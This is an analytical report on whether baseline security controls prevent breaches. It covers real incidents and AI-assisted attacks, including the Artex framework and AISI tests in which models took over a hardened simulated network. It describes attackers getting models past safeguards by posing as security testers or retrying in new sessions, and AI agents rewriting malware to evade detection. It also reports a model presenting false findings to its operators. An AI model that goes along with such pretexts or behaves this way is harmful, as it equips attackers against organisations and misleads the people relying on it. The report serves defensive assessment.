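The preventable share can also mislead in the other direction, because it leaves out attacks that the controls have already stopped. If every organisation applied the basics perfectly, the only breaches left would be those the basics can't stop. The preventable share would then be zero, even though the controls would be doing the most good. A high share is therefore largely a sign that organisations aren't applying the basics fully.

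### Change Healthcare

The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 shows how much harm can follow from one missing control. Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American insurers, pharmacies and doctors, and belongs to UnitedHealth Group, one of the country's largest health companies. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, testified to a Senate committee that May that criminals had used stolen credentials on 12 February to log in to a portal that gave staff remote access to their desktops (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024). The portal did not have multi-factor authentication (MFA), he said. The criminals moved through the network, copied data and, nine days after the first login, launched ransomware that encrypted Change Healthcare's systems.

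The company did not yet know how the attackers had got in, so it cut the connections to Change Healthcare's data centres. This kept the ransomware from spreading to the rest of UnitedHealth but stopped services that much of the health system relied on. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some medical practices struggled to pay their staff. By late April, UnitedHealth had given healthcare providers more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans. Technicians replaced thousands of laptops and rebuilt the data centre network. Southwick (2024) reports that Witty also told the senators he had ordered a $22 million ransom payment.

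Paying the ransom did not undo the theft. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* reports the estimate at the time of the hearing. The company later raised its count to about 190 million people, more than half of the US population.

UnitedHealth knew about MFA and could afford it. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reports that UnitedHealth already required MFA across the whole group, and that Change Healthcare's own experts had published articles recommending such measures. Witty said UnitedHealth was fending off an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds. A security questionnaire would probably have recorded the company as having MFA.

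MFA would very likely have stopped this login, since the criminals had only a password. They might then have tried another portal, or given up and attacked someone else. Good monitoring could also have exposed them during the nine days after they got in. The breach was preventable, so it belongs in any count that supports the observed claim.

The pharmacies and medical practices, though, could not have prevented it, because the weak point was in another company's network. Even with every baseline control in place, they could still have lost their income for weeks.

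### Suppliers and software that many organisations share

Installing software updates is a baseline control, but it can let attackers in when they have compromised the supplier. By September 2019, hackers whom the American government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. In 2020 they hid malicious code in Orion's updates, and around 18,000 customers installed it. The updates came from SolarWinds and carried its genuine digital signature, so customers let the hackers in by doing what security agencies recommend. The hackers then explored far fewer networks in depth, including those of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Badva and colleagues note that the destructive NotPetya malware had earlier spread through an update to an accounting program called MEDoc.

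The hidden code had to contact its operators over the internet, so customers could have cut it off by allowing their Orion servers to reach only approved addresses. This restriction is one of the three controls in the APNIC analysis, which included SolarWinds among its cases. Few organisations restrict outgoing connections this tightly, and the engineer warns that adding such limits to an existing network is difficult, because a server may need some connections only once a month.

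In May 2023, the criminal group Clop attacked many organisations at once through a zero-day in MOVEit Transfer, a program for exchanging large files. Its maker, Progress Software, released a patch within days, but by then Clop had copied files from servers around the world. The theft affected more than 2,000 organisations. Many of them did not use MOVEit themselves but had given their data to a payroll company or other supplier that did. Clop threatened to publish the stolen files instead of encrypting the originals, so backups did not help either.

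The MOVEit flaw is the kind that Such and colleagues counted as partly mitigated, because patching protects a firm only once a patch exists. For many of Clop's victims, the patch came too late. Blocking access to the server from the internet would have stopped the attack, but outsiders need that access to exchange files. Firms could still have reduced their losses by deleting old files. Attacks like this will become more common if AI makes zero-days easier to find.

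Third parties, such as suppliers, were involved in 48 per cent of breaches, according to Verizon figures reported in eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. That share rose by 60 per cent in a year, which implies that it was about 30 per cent before.

Baseline controls could have stopped many of the 48 per cent of breaches that involved a third party, but the customer was in no position to apply them. Often the supplier lacked the basics, as Change Healthcare did. Help Net Security reports that only 23 per cent of third-party organisations had fully fixed the gaps in MFA on their cloud accounts. A customer can ask for the controls in a contract, give suppliers less access and less data, and plan for a supplier's failure, but it can't patch the supplier's servers. This is a problem for the conditional claim, which concerns an organisation that applies the controls fully to its own systems.

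### State attackers and persistence

Hackers who work for governments often want a particular target and have years to reach it. They are often involved in attacks on essential services. According to Horne, as reported by RUSI, about 75 per cent of the more than 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure in the year to May 2026 were believed to have links to states.

An attacker's persistence reduces the value of controls that only make each attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose baseline controls cut the chance of a break-in from 20 per cent per attempt to 2 per cent. They prevent nine out of ten breaches by criminals who try once and leave. But an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts still has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting in at least once. Without the controls that chance would be almost 100 per cent, so they prevent only about a third of these breaches.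 Real attempts are not independent, since a closed port stays closed however often someone tries it. Monitoring also helps, because each failed attempt is another chance to notice the attacker.

Persistent attackers still use basic weaknesses when they find them. The NCSC recounts that its predecessor, CESG, investigated intrusions at several large organisations and judged the attackers capable but their techniques far from cutting-edge. CESG concluded that one or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing, and those five became the Cyber Essentials scheme. This judgement was also made with hindsight. CESG could see which weaknesses the attackers had used, but not what they would have done without them.

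Horne's 75 per cent describes who was behind the incidents, but not which controls were missing or how much harm was done. It also covers only the cases that the NCSC handled, and an intelligence agency is more likely to hear about state hackers than about ordinary criminals. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Horne told a conference in April that most of the gravest incidents now come directly or indirectly from states, but that criminal threats such as ransomware remain the most common risk for organisations. RUSI's *Times Radio with John Pienaar* (2025) quotes an analyst who thought crime was having the biggest impact on Britain, and who gave as examples the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover.

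Much of the harm that state hackers could do hasn't happened yet. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) describes Horne's warning about "prepositioning", in which hackers gain access to essential systems so that they can cause mass disruption during a future conflict. His clearest example was Volt Typhoon, a campaign linked to the Chinese state that targeted American infrastructure. Such an intrusion may cost its victim almost nothing for years, so it hardly appears in insurance claims or annual loss figures.

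### Fraud that breaches no system

In many frauds, the victim sends the money willingly after a message or call from someone who seems to be a manager, a relative or an investment adviser. Patches and firewalls have no effect on these frauds because the criminal doesn't need to break into anything.

Fraud accounts for most of the losses that Americans report to the FBI. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts cyber-enabled fraud at $17.7 billion, or 85 per cent of the total.

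That percentage understates the part intrusions play. According to PPC Land, the FBI's report puts ransomware losses at just over $32 million for the whole year, yet UnitedHealth's ransom in 2024 alone was $22 million. The FBI's figure clearly misses most of the cost of ransomware. Its fraud figure is also incomplete because, as CyberScoop points out, the totals depend entirely on what victims choose to report. Even so, fraud would still be a large part of total harm after any reasonable correction.

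The FBI first counted complaints that mention AI in its report on 2025. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported losses. The table combines the FBI's figures for losses by type of crime with the AI figures from PPC Land.

| Type of crime | Reported losses in 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
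| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Tech support fraud | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Personal data breach | $1.3 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 4% |

Criminals use chatbots to write messages in the style of a company's chief executive, and cloned voices to back up those messages by phone. Fake videos of celebrities advertise investment clubs. In "distress scams", a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a family member in an emergency. These scams cost victims more than $5 million.

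Employment fraud is different because money is often not the main goal. Applicants use faked voices or video in online interviews, and the FBI believes they aim to get into the employer's private network. If they are hired, the IT department gives them a genuine account with MFA.

The true share of fraud that involves AI is probably well above 4 per cent, because analysts counted a complaint only if the victim mentioned AI, and victims don't notice a good fake. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the bureau's warning that the numbers may be too low. However, some victims may have mentioned AI only because the fraudsters were selling a fake AI investment product, which would inflate the figure.

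Neither correction would show how much of the $20.877 billion criminals would have failed to steal without AI. A criminal who used a chatbot to write a convincing email might have written one almost as good without it, and the loss would still count as AI-related. The 2025 data does show that criminals use AI in many kinds of fraud, but the FBI has no matching figure for 2024, so nobody can yet say whether AI-related fraud is growing faster than other fraud.

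The checks that Resilience recommends for transfers also work against cloned voices and faked videos. A second person approves any large payment, and whoever receives the request calls the supposed sender back on a number already on file, never one from the message. Calling back also protects a grandparent who gets a distressed call. In some cases of business email compromise, the criminal has taken over a colleague's real mailbox, and MFA makes that harder.

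If these checks fail, a quick report to the bank can still stop some of the money from being lost. In 2025, an FBI team that works with banks to freeze fraudulent transfers froze $679 million (58 per cent) of the $1.16 billion in thefts it tried to stop.

Investment fraud, the largest category, is harder to stop with such checks. The victim believes in the investment and often pays over weeks or months, so there is no suspicious request to verify, and a call back would only reach the same criminals. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI and the Secret Service look for and contact people being defrauded through cryptocurrency investments. They reached 3,780 victims in 2025, 78 per cent of whom had not realised they were being scammed.

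## What have attackers done with AI so far?

Attackers have used AI against hundreds of organisations since mid-2025, mostly by exploiting familiar kinds of weakness. If the claim about observed attacks is right, baseline controls would have stopped most of them. Checking this requires knowing how each attacker got in, which victims and investigators often don't disclose.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

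Some of the earliest detailed accounts come from the AI developer Anthropic, which can see what people ask its Claude models to do. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a programming assistant, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

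The criminal had Claude scan thousands of VPN gateways, the devices staff use to connect to a company network from outside, and pick out vulnerable ones. Inside a network, Claude disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools and helped collect passwords. It also analysed the victims' financial records to suggest how much each could pay. The criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in the ransom notes.

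Anthropic later wrote that these intrusions began with compromised VPNs. MFA and prompt patching on the VPN gateways would probably have stopped most of them, although Anthropic does not say how many gateways were breached with a stolen password and how many through a software flaw. Backups would not have helped, as with Clop's thefts from MOVEit servers.

A Chinese state-sponsored group gave Claude much more independence that September. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms testing defences. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning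 a target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing code to exploit it. A human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything.

The group relied mainly on free, widely available hacking tools, which fits the view that AI has added speed more than new techniques. But Anthropic does not say whether patches existed for the flaws Claude found, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether basic security controls would have kept the group out.

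### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

A case from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, supports the observed claim much more clearly. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or about 15 a day.

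The firewalls' owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second factor. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls' software. Closing the pages or requiring a second factor would have stopped the logins. Cyber Essentials already restricts this kind of exposure.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write software. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete internal layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more systems. AWS thinks an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team.

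The attacker also left plans and notes on a publicly accessible server, so the investigators could read about both failures and successes. The notes list patched services, closed ports, and known flaws that did not apply to the victim's software. The attacker judged one victim's most important systems to be "well-protected". When a network was hardened, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

Most breach data omits such failures. Here the controls blocked an attacker who had AI help and was actively trying to get further, rather than just making other firms look like easier targets. But the attacker had only low to medium skill and could not repair a failed exploit even with AI. The notes are therefore good evidence that the conditional claim holds against attackers of this kind, but only weak evidence that it holds against more capable ones.

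### Ready-made attack frameworks

By autumn 2026, attackers could download an agentic attack framework instead of having to build such tools themselves. These frameworks let a language model run the steps of an intrusion with little human direction. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the framework turns it into commands that several AI agents carry out. Developers originally made these frameworks for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own network attacked to find weak points.

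The best-known tool is Artex, which its developer released for free in July 2026. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals were using it by August. Artex has no AI model of its own and connects to outside ones. On the attackers' systems that researchers examined, the most common were cheap Chinese models from the DeepSeek Flash family, which had no visible safeguards against requests framed as security testing.

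The developer took Artex down on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it (Greig, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, 2026), but other people already had copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet by late November, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

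The FBI links Artex to the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. It also describes an attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service that gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 downstream accounts. The security company CrowdStrike has linked an October campaign against more than 200 organisations to a group it calls Vapor Panda, which used the same tool. Otto (2026) adds in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that recent breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the nonprofit College Board have been linked to frameworks of this type.

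The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) describes more than ten days of disruption to payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. Part of the disruption came from the Commission taking several services offline as a precaution. The Commission found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. POLITICO reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified Artex. The Commission has not said how the attackers got in, so the case is not yet evidence for or against the observed claim.

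### What the agencies found

On 24 November, NCSC staff published their assessment of these attacks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). They found no new weaknesses and wrote that the tools the AI agents use "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", as quoted by Martin. But attackers with a framework move faster, search more thoroughly, adjust at once when something fails, and can keep going. They can now find within minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

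America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) came to the same conclusion a week later in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). CISA wrote that these frameworks increase the speed and number of attacks and the variety of routes attackers try, but don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. By then, CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

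The NCSC's best-known statement is that good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen, but most people quote only part of it. The full version, given in Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, also lists technical controls suited to the organisation's own technology and modern approaches such as zero trust, which means designing a network so that every request for access is checked separately, even when it comes from inside. This goes well beyond the minimum standard, Cyber Essentials. The statement therefore supports the view that good security would have stopped these attacks, but not quite that Cyber Essentials would have.

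The two agencies' evidence also differs on how much time defenders have. NCSC staff regard the frameworks' noisy traffic as an advantage for defenders. The FBI agrees that the traffic may trigger alerts, but it has seen intruders go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. A firm whose staff read alerts the next morning would be too late to stop them. The FBI recommends in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) that systems automatically cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines, with people reviewing the decision afterwards.

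Other controls have worked against Artex. The FBI saw security software on individual machines block attackers who tried to reach the servers that manage a network's accounts. It also saw the attackers make a list of the Windows machines that did not run CrowdStrike's version of this software. Such gaps were always a weakness, but an attacker can now have an agent look for all of them.

### Familiar mistakes that have no patch

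A "known weakness" can be a known vulnerability in a particular product, which a patch fixes, or a well-known type of mistake that a firm's programmers have made in its own website. There is no patch for the second kind, so the firm has to find the mistake before an attacker does.

The FBI lists 15 ways attackers using Artex first gained access. Five involve passwords, keys or trusted connections, such as weak administrator passwords and leaked VPN logins. The other ten are mistakes in how someone built or set up a web application, such as a page that accepts file uploads from anyone or a data service that requires no login. The FBI does not say how common each was, or how many of the ten occurred in commercial products with patches available. Still, judging by the list, a firm could install every patch on time and remain exposed to many of these attacks.

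A case from Argentina shows how little an attacker now needs to know. Johnson reports that Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, described an attacker who picked a healthcare organisation and asked an AI agent to find a way in. Ninety minutes later the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets text typed into a website reach the database as a command. Programmers have known how to avoid this mistake for more than two decades. Loui said that many attackers use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, if necessary by trying again in a new session.

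CrowdStrike does not say whether the flaw was in a commercial product or in custom code. If it was in custom code, the organisation could have met every Cyber Essentials requirement and still been vulnerable, because the scheme does not cover it.

Many such flaws used to be safe in practice because skilled attackers had better uses for their time than spending a week testing a supplier portal or an old staff application. The FBI finds that Artex is particularly good at exploiting neglected systems like these. The FBI also warns that AI-aided attackers quickly combine several minor configuration errors to take control of a network, so a firm that fixes its flaws in order of severity may leave these errors until last.

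Reducing the attack surface protects against all of this better than patching does, because it works even if nobody has discovered the flaw. But a hospital or a bank needs some of its custom applications to be publicly accessible, and the code in those has to be secure.

### Have attackers used zero-days found by AI?

A zero-day that AI discovered and attackers then used would be a direct exception to the agencies' account. Three cases from 2026 come close.

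In May, Google reported that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit "that we believe was developed with AI", as quoted in Computing's *Criminals have already used AI to create a zero-day exploit*. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. A model appeared to have found a mistaken assumption in the tool's login code that let an attacker skip the second factor. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the exploit's code, which had overly explanatory comments and a made-up severity rating. Google alerted the tool's maker, and a patch came out before the criminals could carry out their planned mass attack.

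Even this exploit relied on an ordinary weakness, since it worked only if the attacker already had a user's login details, as Dallas Express notes in *AI Just Built Its First Real Zero-Day Hack*. Firms that kept the tool off the public internet would also have been at much lower risk.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks that spring. The activist used a flaw in WordPress, software that runs many of the world's websites, to create administrator accounts without a password. Claude helped develop and debug the exploit, which worked on at least four sites. Patching could not have prevented this, because the flaw was previously undocumented. The activist also tampered with a victim's backups, so that restoring the site would have brought the infection back.

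Anthropic's third example is a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, who ran Claude around the clock to find new flaws. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances within a month. The group also confirmed, in its own laboratory, several unknown flaws in a major product that companies use to detect intrusions. It targeted about 50 organisations and tried to exploit the same types of network appliance at government bodies abroad. But in at least some of its intrusions, it got in through weak or stolen passwords and exposed management consoles.

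None of these accounts confirms every step from AI finding a zero-day to an attacker using it on a victim. The criminals Google reported had a zero-day that AI seems to have found, but no known victims. The activist had victims, but Anthropic does not say whether Claude or the activist discovered the flaw. The students had possible zero-days from AI, but Anthropic reports no break-in that used one. These gaps probably have more to do with what investigators can confirm than with what attackers can do. As of early December 2026, zero-days are a real but small exception to the observed claim.

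### Ways around other controls

Patching doesn't stop zero-days, and AI has also helped attackers get past the other baseline controls. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the hackers behind the SolarWinds attack. The operators' AI agents checked whether security products detected their malicious software. If any did, the agents rewrote the software and retested it until none detected it.

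Anti-malware programs that look for known malicious code are of limited use against an attacker who can replace the code this easily. A list of approved applications, which Cyber Essentials accepts as an alternative, should work better because it blocks any program that is not on it. Analysts told Johnson that attackers in general are increasingly writing new software for each victim.

The Russian operators also got around MFA, using device code phishing. They persuaded victims to approve the operators' own login on a genuine Microsoft sign-in page, so the victims completed the whole login for them, including the second factor. The operators took email from at least eight organisations this way. An administrator can prevent this by switching off device code login, which counts as secure configuration but is easy to overlook.

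Criminals connected with ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, mostly avoided login pages. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched the code for keys and passwords that programmers had left in it. Such keys identify one program to another, so there is no person to ask for a second factor. In one of the group's attacks, the criminals used a single stolen developer key to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they breached a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, none of which could have prevented the theft.

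### Would baseline controls have stopped these attacks?

| Case | Reported by | Targets | What the AI did | Way in | Would baseline controls have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Anthropic | At least 17 organisations | Scanned gateways, collected passwords, wrote ransom notes | Compromised VPNs | Probably, through MFA and patching |
| Chinese state espionage, 2025 | Anthropic | About 30, with a handful breached | 80 to 90% of the tactical work | Flaws that Claude found | Unknown |
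| FortiGate firewalls, early 2026 | AWS | More than 600 devices | Planned attacks, wrote software | Exposed management pages and weak passwords | Yes |
| Administration tool, 2026 | Axios | No known victims | Apparently found the flaw and wrote the exploit | Zero-day plus a valid password | Partly; patching would not have helped |
| European political groups, 2026 | Anthropic | At least four websites through the flaw | Helped develop the exploit | Undocumented WordPress flaw | Probably not |
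| Chinese student group, 2026 | Anthropic | About 50 | Searched for flaws, ran reconnaissance | Weak passwords and exposed consoles, among others | Partly |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Anthropic | More than 20 | Ran phishing, rewrote malicious software | Device code phishing, stolen VPN logins | Partly |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Anthropic | Many, including a provider with about 200 affected customers | Nearly all the work in one breach | Mostly leaked keys and stolen logins | Partly |
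| South Korean finance, 2026 | FBI | Data on about 67,000 people | Automated the intrusion | Not stated | Unknown |
| ConnectWise customers, 2026 | FBI | More than 2,250 accounts | Automated the intrusion | Not stated; reached through a supplier | Unknown |
| European Commission, 2026 | Martin | One institution | Not stated | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Argentine healthcare, reported 2026 | Johnson | One organisation | Found and exploited the flaw in 90 minutes | SQL injection | Unknown |

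Baseline controls would clearly or probably have stopped only two of the 12 cases, which is far from "nearly everything". They would have helped in four more and probably would not have helped in one. The other five are impossible to judge.

However, the table is not a fair sample of AI-aided attacks. Six of the 12 cases come from Anthropic, which wrote in September that it had chosen the most notable and novel activity and that the cases "aren't typical misuse". The NCSC sees far more of the ordinary attacks, in which weak passwords and unpatched servers are likely to be more common, so its judgement is the better guide to the typical case. But it has not published the number of incidents behind "nearly everything" or a list of the missing controls, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of incidents was preventable or check how much of the judgement depends on measures beyond the basics.

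### Which attacks get counted

Investigators usually learn that an attacker used AI because the attacker was careless. AWS found notes on a server that an attacker had left open, and Google noticed odd comments in an attacker's code. The FBI tells defenders to look for the word "artex" in file names and in the labels that programs send to websites. An attacker can change both in seconds. An attacker who hides these signs looks like any other intruder or goes unnoticed.

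This biases the record towards the observed claim. Lack of skill probably explains why the person behind the FortiGate campaign failed against patched systems and also failed to protect their notes. If skilled attackers are better at both beating baseline controls and hiding their use of AI, the known cases will make the controls look more effective than they are.

AI developers can observe attackers who leave no traces on the victim's network. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) notes that these were only the banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Anthropic also cannot see what people do with DeepSeek's models, which most Artex users seem to prefer.

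Nearly everyone who reports these attacks has something to sell or promote. AWS ends its account by recommending several of its own security products, and CrowdStrike sells protection against the groups it tracks. Both gain if customers take the threat seriously, but they gain little from telling them that closing a management page would have been enough. The NCSC's incentive matters more for the observed claim, because part of its job is to persuade organisations to adopt the basics, which gives it a reason to stress how well they work. CISA agrees with the NCSC, but this is only partly reassuring because CISA has the same job.

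People can also wrongly attribute incidents to AI. The FBI published its warning about Artex on 13 November, the same day as a nationwide halt to US flights and a day after a widespread Microsoft 365 outage. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking Artex to either disruption or to the other failures that followed.

Many would-be attackers are also still learning. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums are asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn how to run the frameworks. He is watching for criminals to sell attacks as a hosted service, as they already do with ransomware, so that buyers wouldn't need to learn the frameworks themselves. Italy's cybersecurity agency has already seen a working setup in which one agent assigned tasks to five others, which compromised large numbers of systems within hours and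 sometimes wrote new code during the attack to avoid security tools.

Most of these attackers were not using the best models available. Artex users mainly chose cheap Chinese models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the cases it published in September. The incidents since 2025 therefore show how well baseline controls work against inexpensive or older AI, often used by unskilled attackers. The main evidence on stronger models comes from tests on simulated networks.

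## Can AI break into a network where the basics are in place?

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a simulated company network with strong security controls. This is the most direct test so far of the conditional claim that an organisation which fully applies baseline controls stays at low risk even as attackers' AI improves. The result counts against the claim but doesn't refute it, because the network lacked some protections a careful organisation would have, most importantly someone watching for intruders.

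### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated network that people or AI models can attack without harming anyone. In AISI's tests, the model controls one machine loaded with common hacking tools. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. This cycle can continue for hours or days.

Evaluators used to rely on capture-the-flag challenges, separate puzzles in which the model exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI moved to ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. A real intrusion also takes many steps in a row. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 96 per cent of the time completes the whole attack only 27 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, the completion rate rises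 to 52 per cent.

In AISI's early ranges, the designers deliberately left a route to the goal. This makes a success easy to misread, because a break-in depends on two things:

chance of a break-in = chance that a usable route exists × chance that the attacker finds and completes it

Baseline controls work mostly by lowering the chance that a network contains a route an attacker can use. A test range with a planted route guarantees that one exists, so it measures only the attacker's skill. A model that succeeds there could also break into a badly run network, but it might find no way into a well-run one. Failure is easier to interpret, because a model that cannot follow a planted route will probably struggle on a network without one.

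### The Last Ones, a weakly defended network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that it would take people about 20 hours. The attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Reaching the database involves stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine.

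In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* similarly found that, across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each doubling of the computing power used in an attack added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

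In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, raising the success rate per step from about 96 to 98 per cent would be enough to double the completion rate from three in ten to six in ten.

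AISI could not say from these results whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a similar warning from AISI's May results, so the conditional claim was still effectively untested.

### Zero Energy, a hardened network

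AISI built its next ranges to fill this gap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of them, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its design in more detail. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

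The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate account systems for ordinary business, network management and research, so an intruder who controls one should not automatically control the others. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and security software runs on individual devices. The models start without login details for any company account. Their goal is to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems, which they prove by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this goal.

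| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected it to hold for much longer. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

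AISI reports that the models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. They also used knowledge of cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

British and American agencies found that AI mainly sped up familiar techniques in the real attacks of 2026. The work on Zero Energy, by contrast, is closer to a custom attack, the kind that used to need specialists. At a median cost of $168, such attacks would no longer require the specialist skill that keeps most attackers away from well-run networks.

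GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its true success rate on this network above about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But every run was on the same network. If a network has one usable hole, a capable model may find it every time, while a similar network without the hole might withstand every attack. AISI has therefore shown that the models reliably find a way in when one exists, but not how many hardened networks have one. One run on each of 12 different networks would have been better evidence of how many do.

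### Which way the limitations push the result

AISI lists many ways in which Zero Energy differs from a real network. Some made the attack easier and some made it harder.

| Condition of the test | Effect on the attack | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Easier than with the public model | The model did not refuse to help |
| No security team | Easier | Nobody investigated alerts or removed the intruder |
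| Some Windows protections were off | Easier | One of them protects stored login secrets |
| Patches dated from before September 2026 | Easier | Later fixes were missing |
| A router was misconfigured | Easier | The models could reach internal systems from the start |
| The goal was narrow | Easier | The models did not have to steal data, keep their access or cause damage |
| No cloud services | Unclear | There was less to attack, but also no cloud-based security tools |
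| No real users or old systems | Harder | There was nobody to trick and there were few forgotten weaknesses |
| The network was small | Unclear | There were fewer ways in, but less to search |
| No internet access | Harder | The models could not look anything up |
| No human help | Harder | An expert could have steered a model that was stuck |

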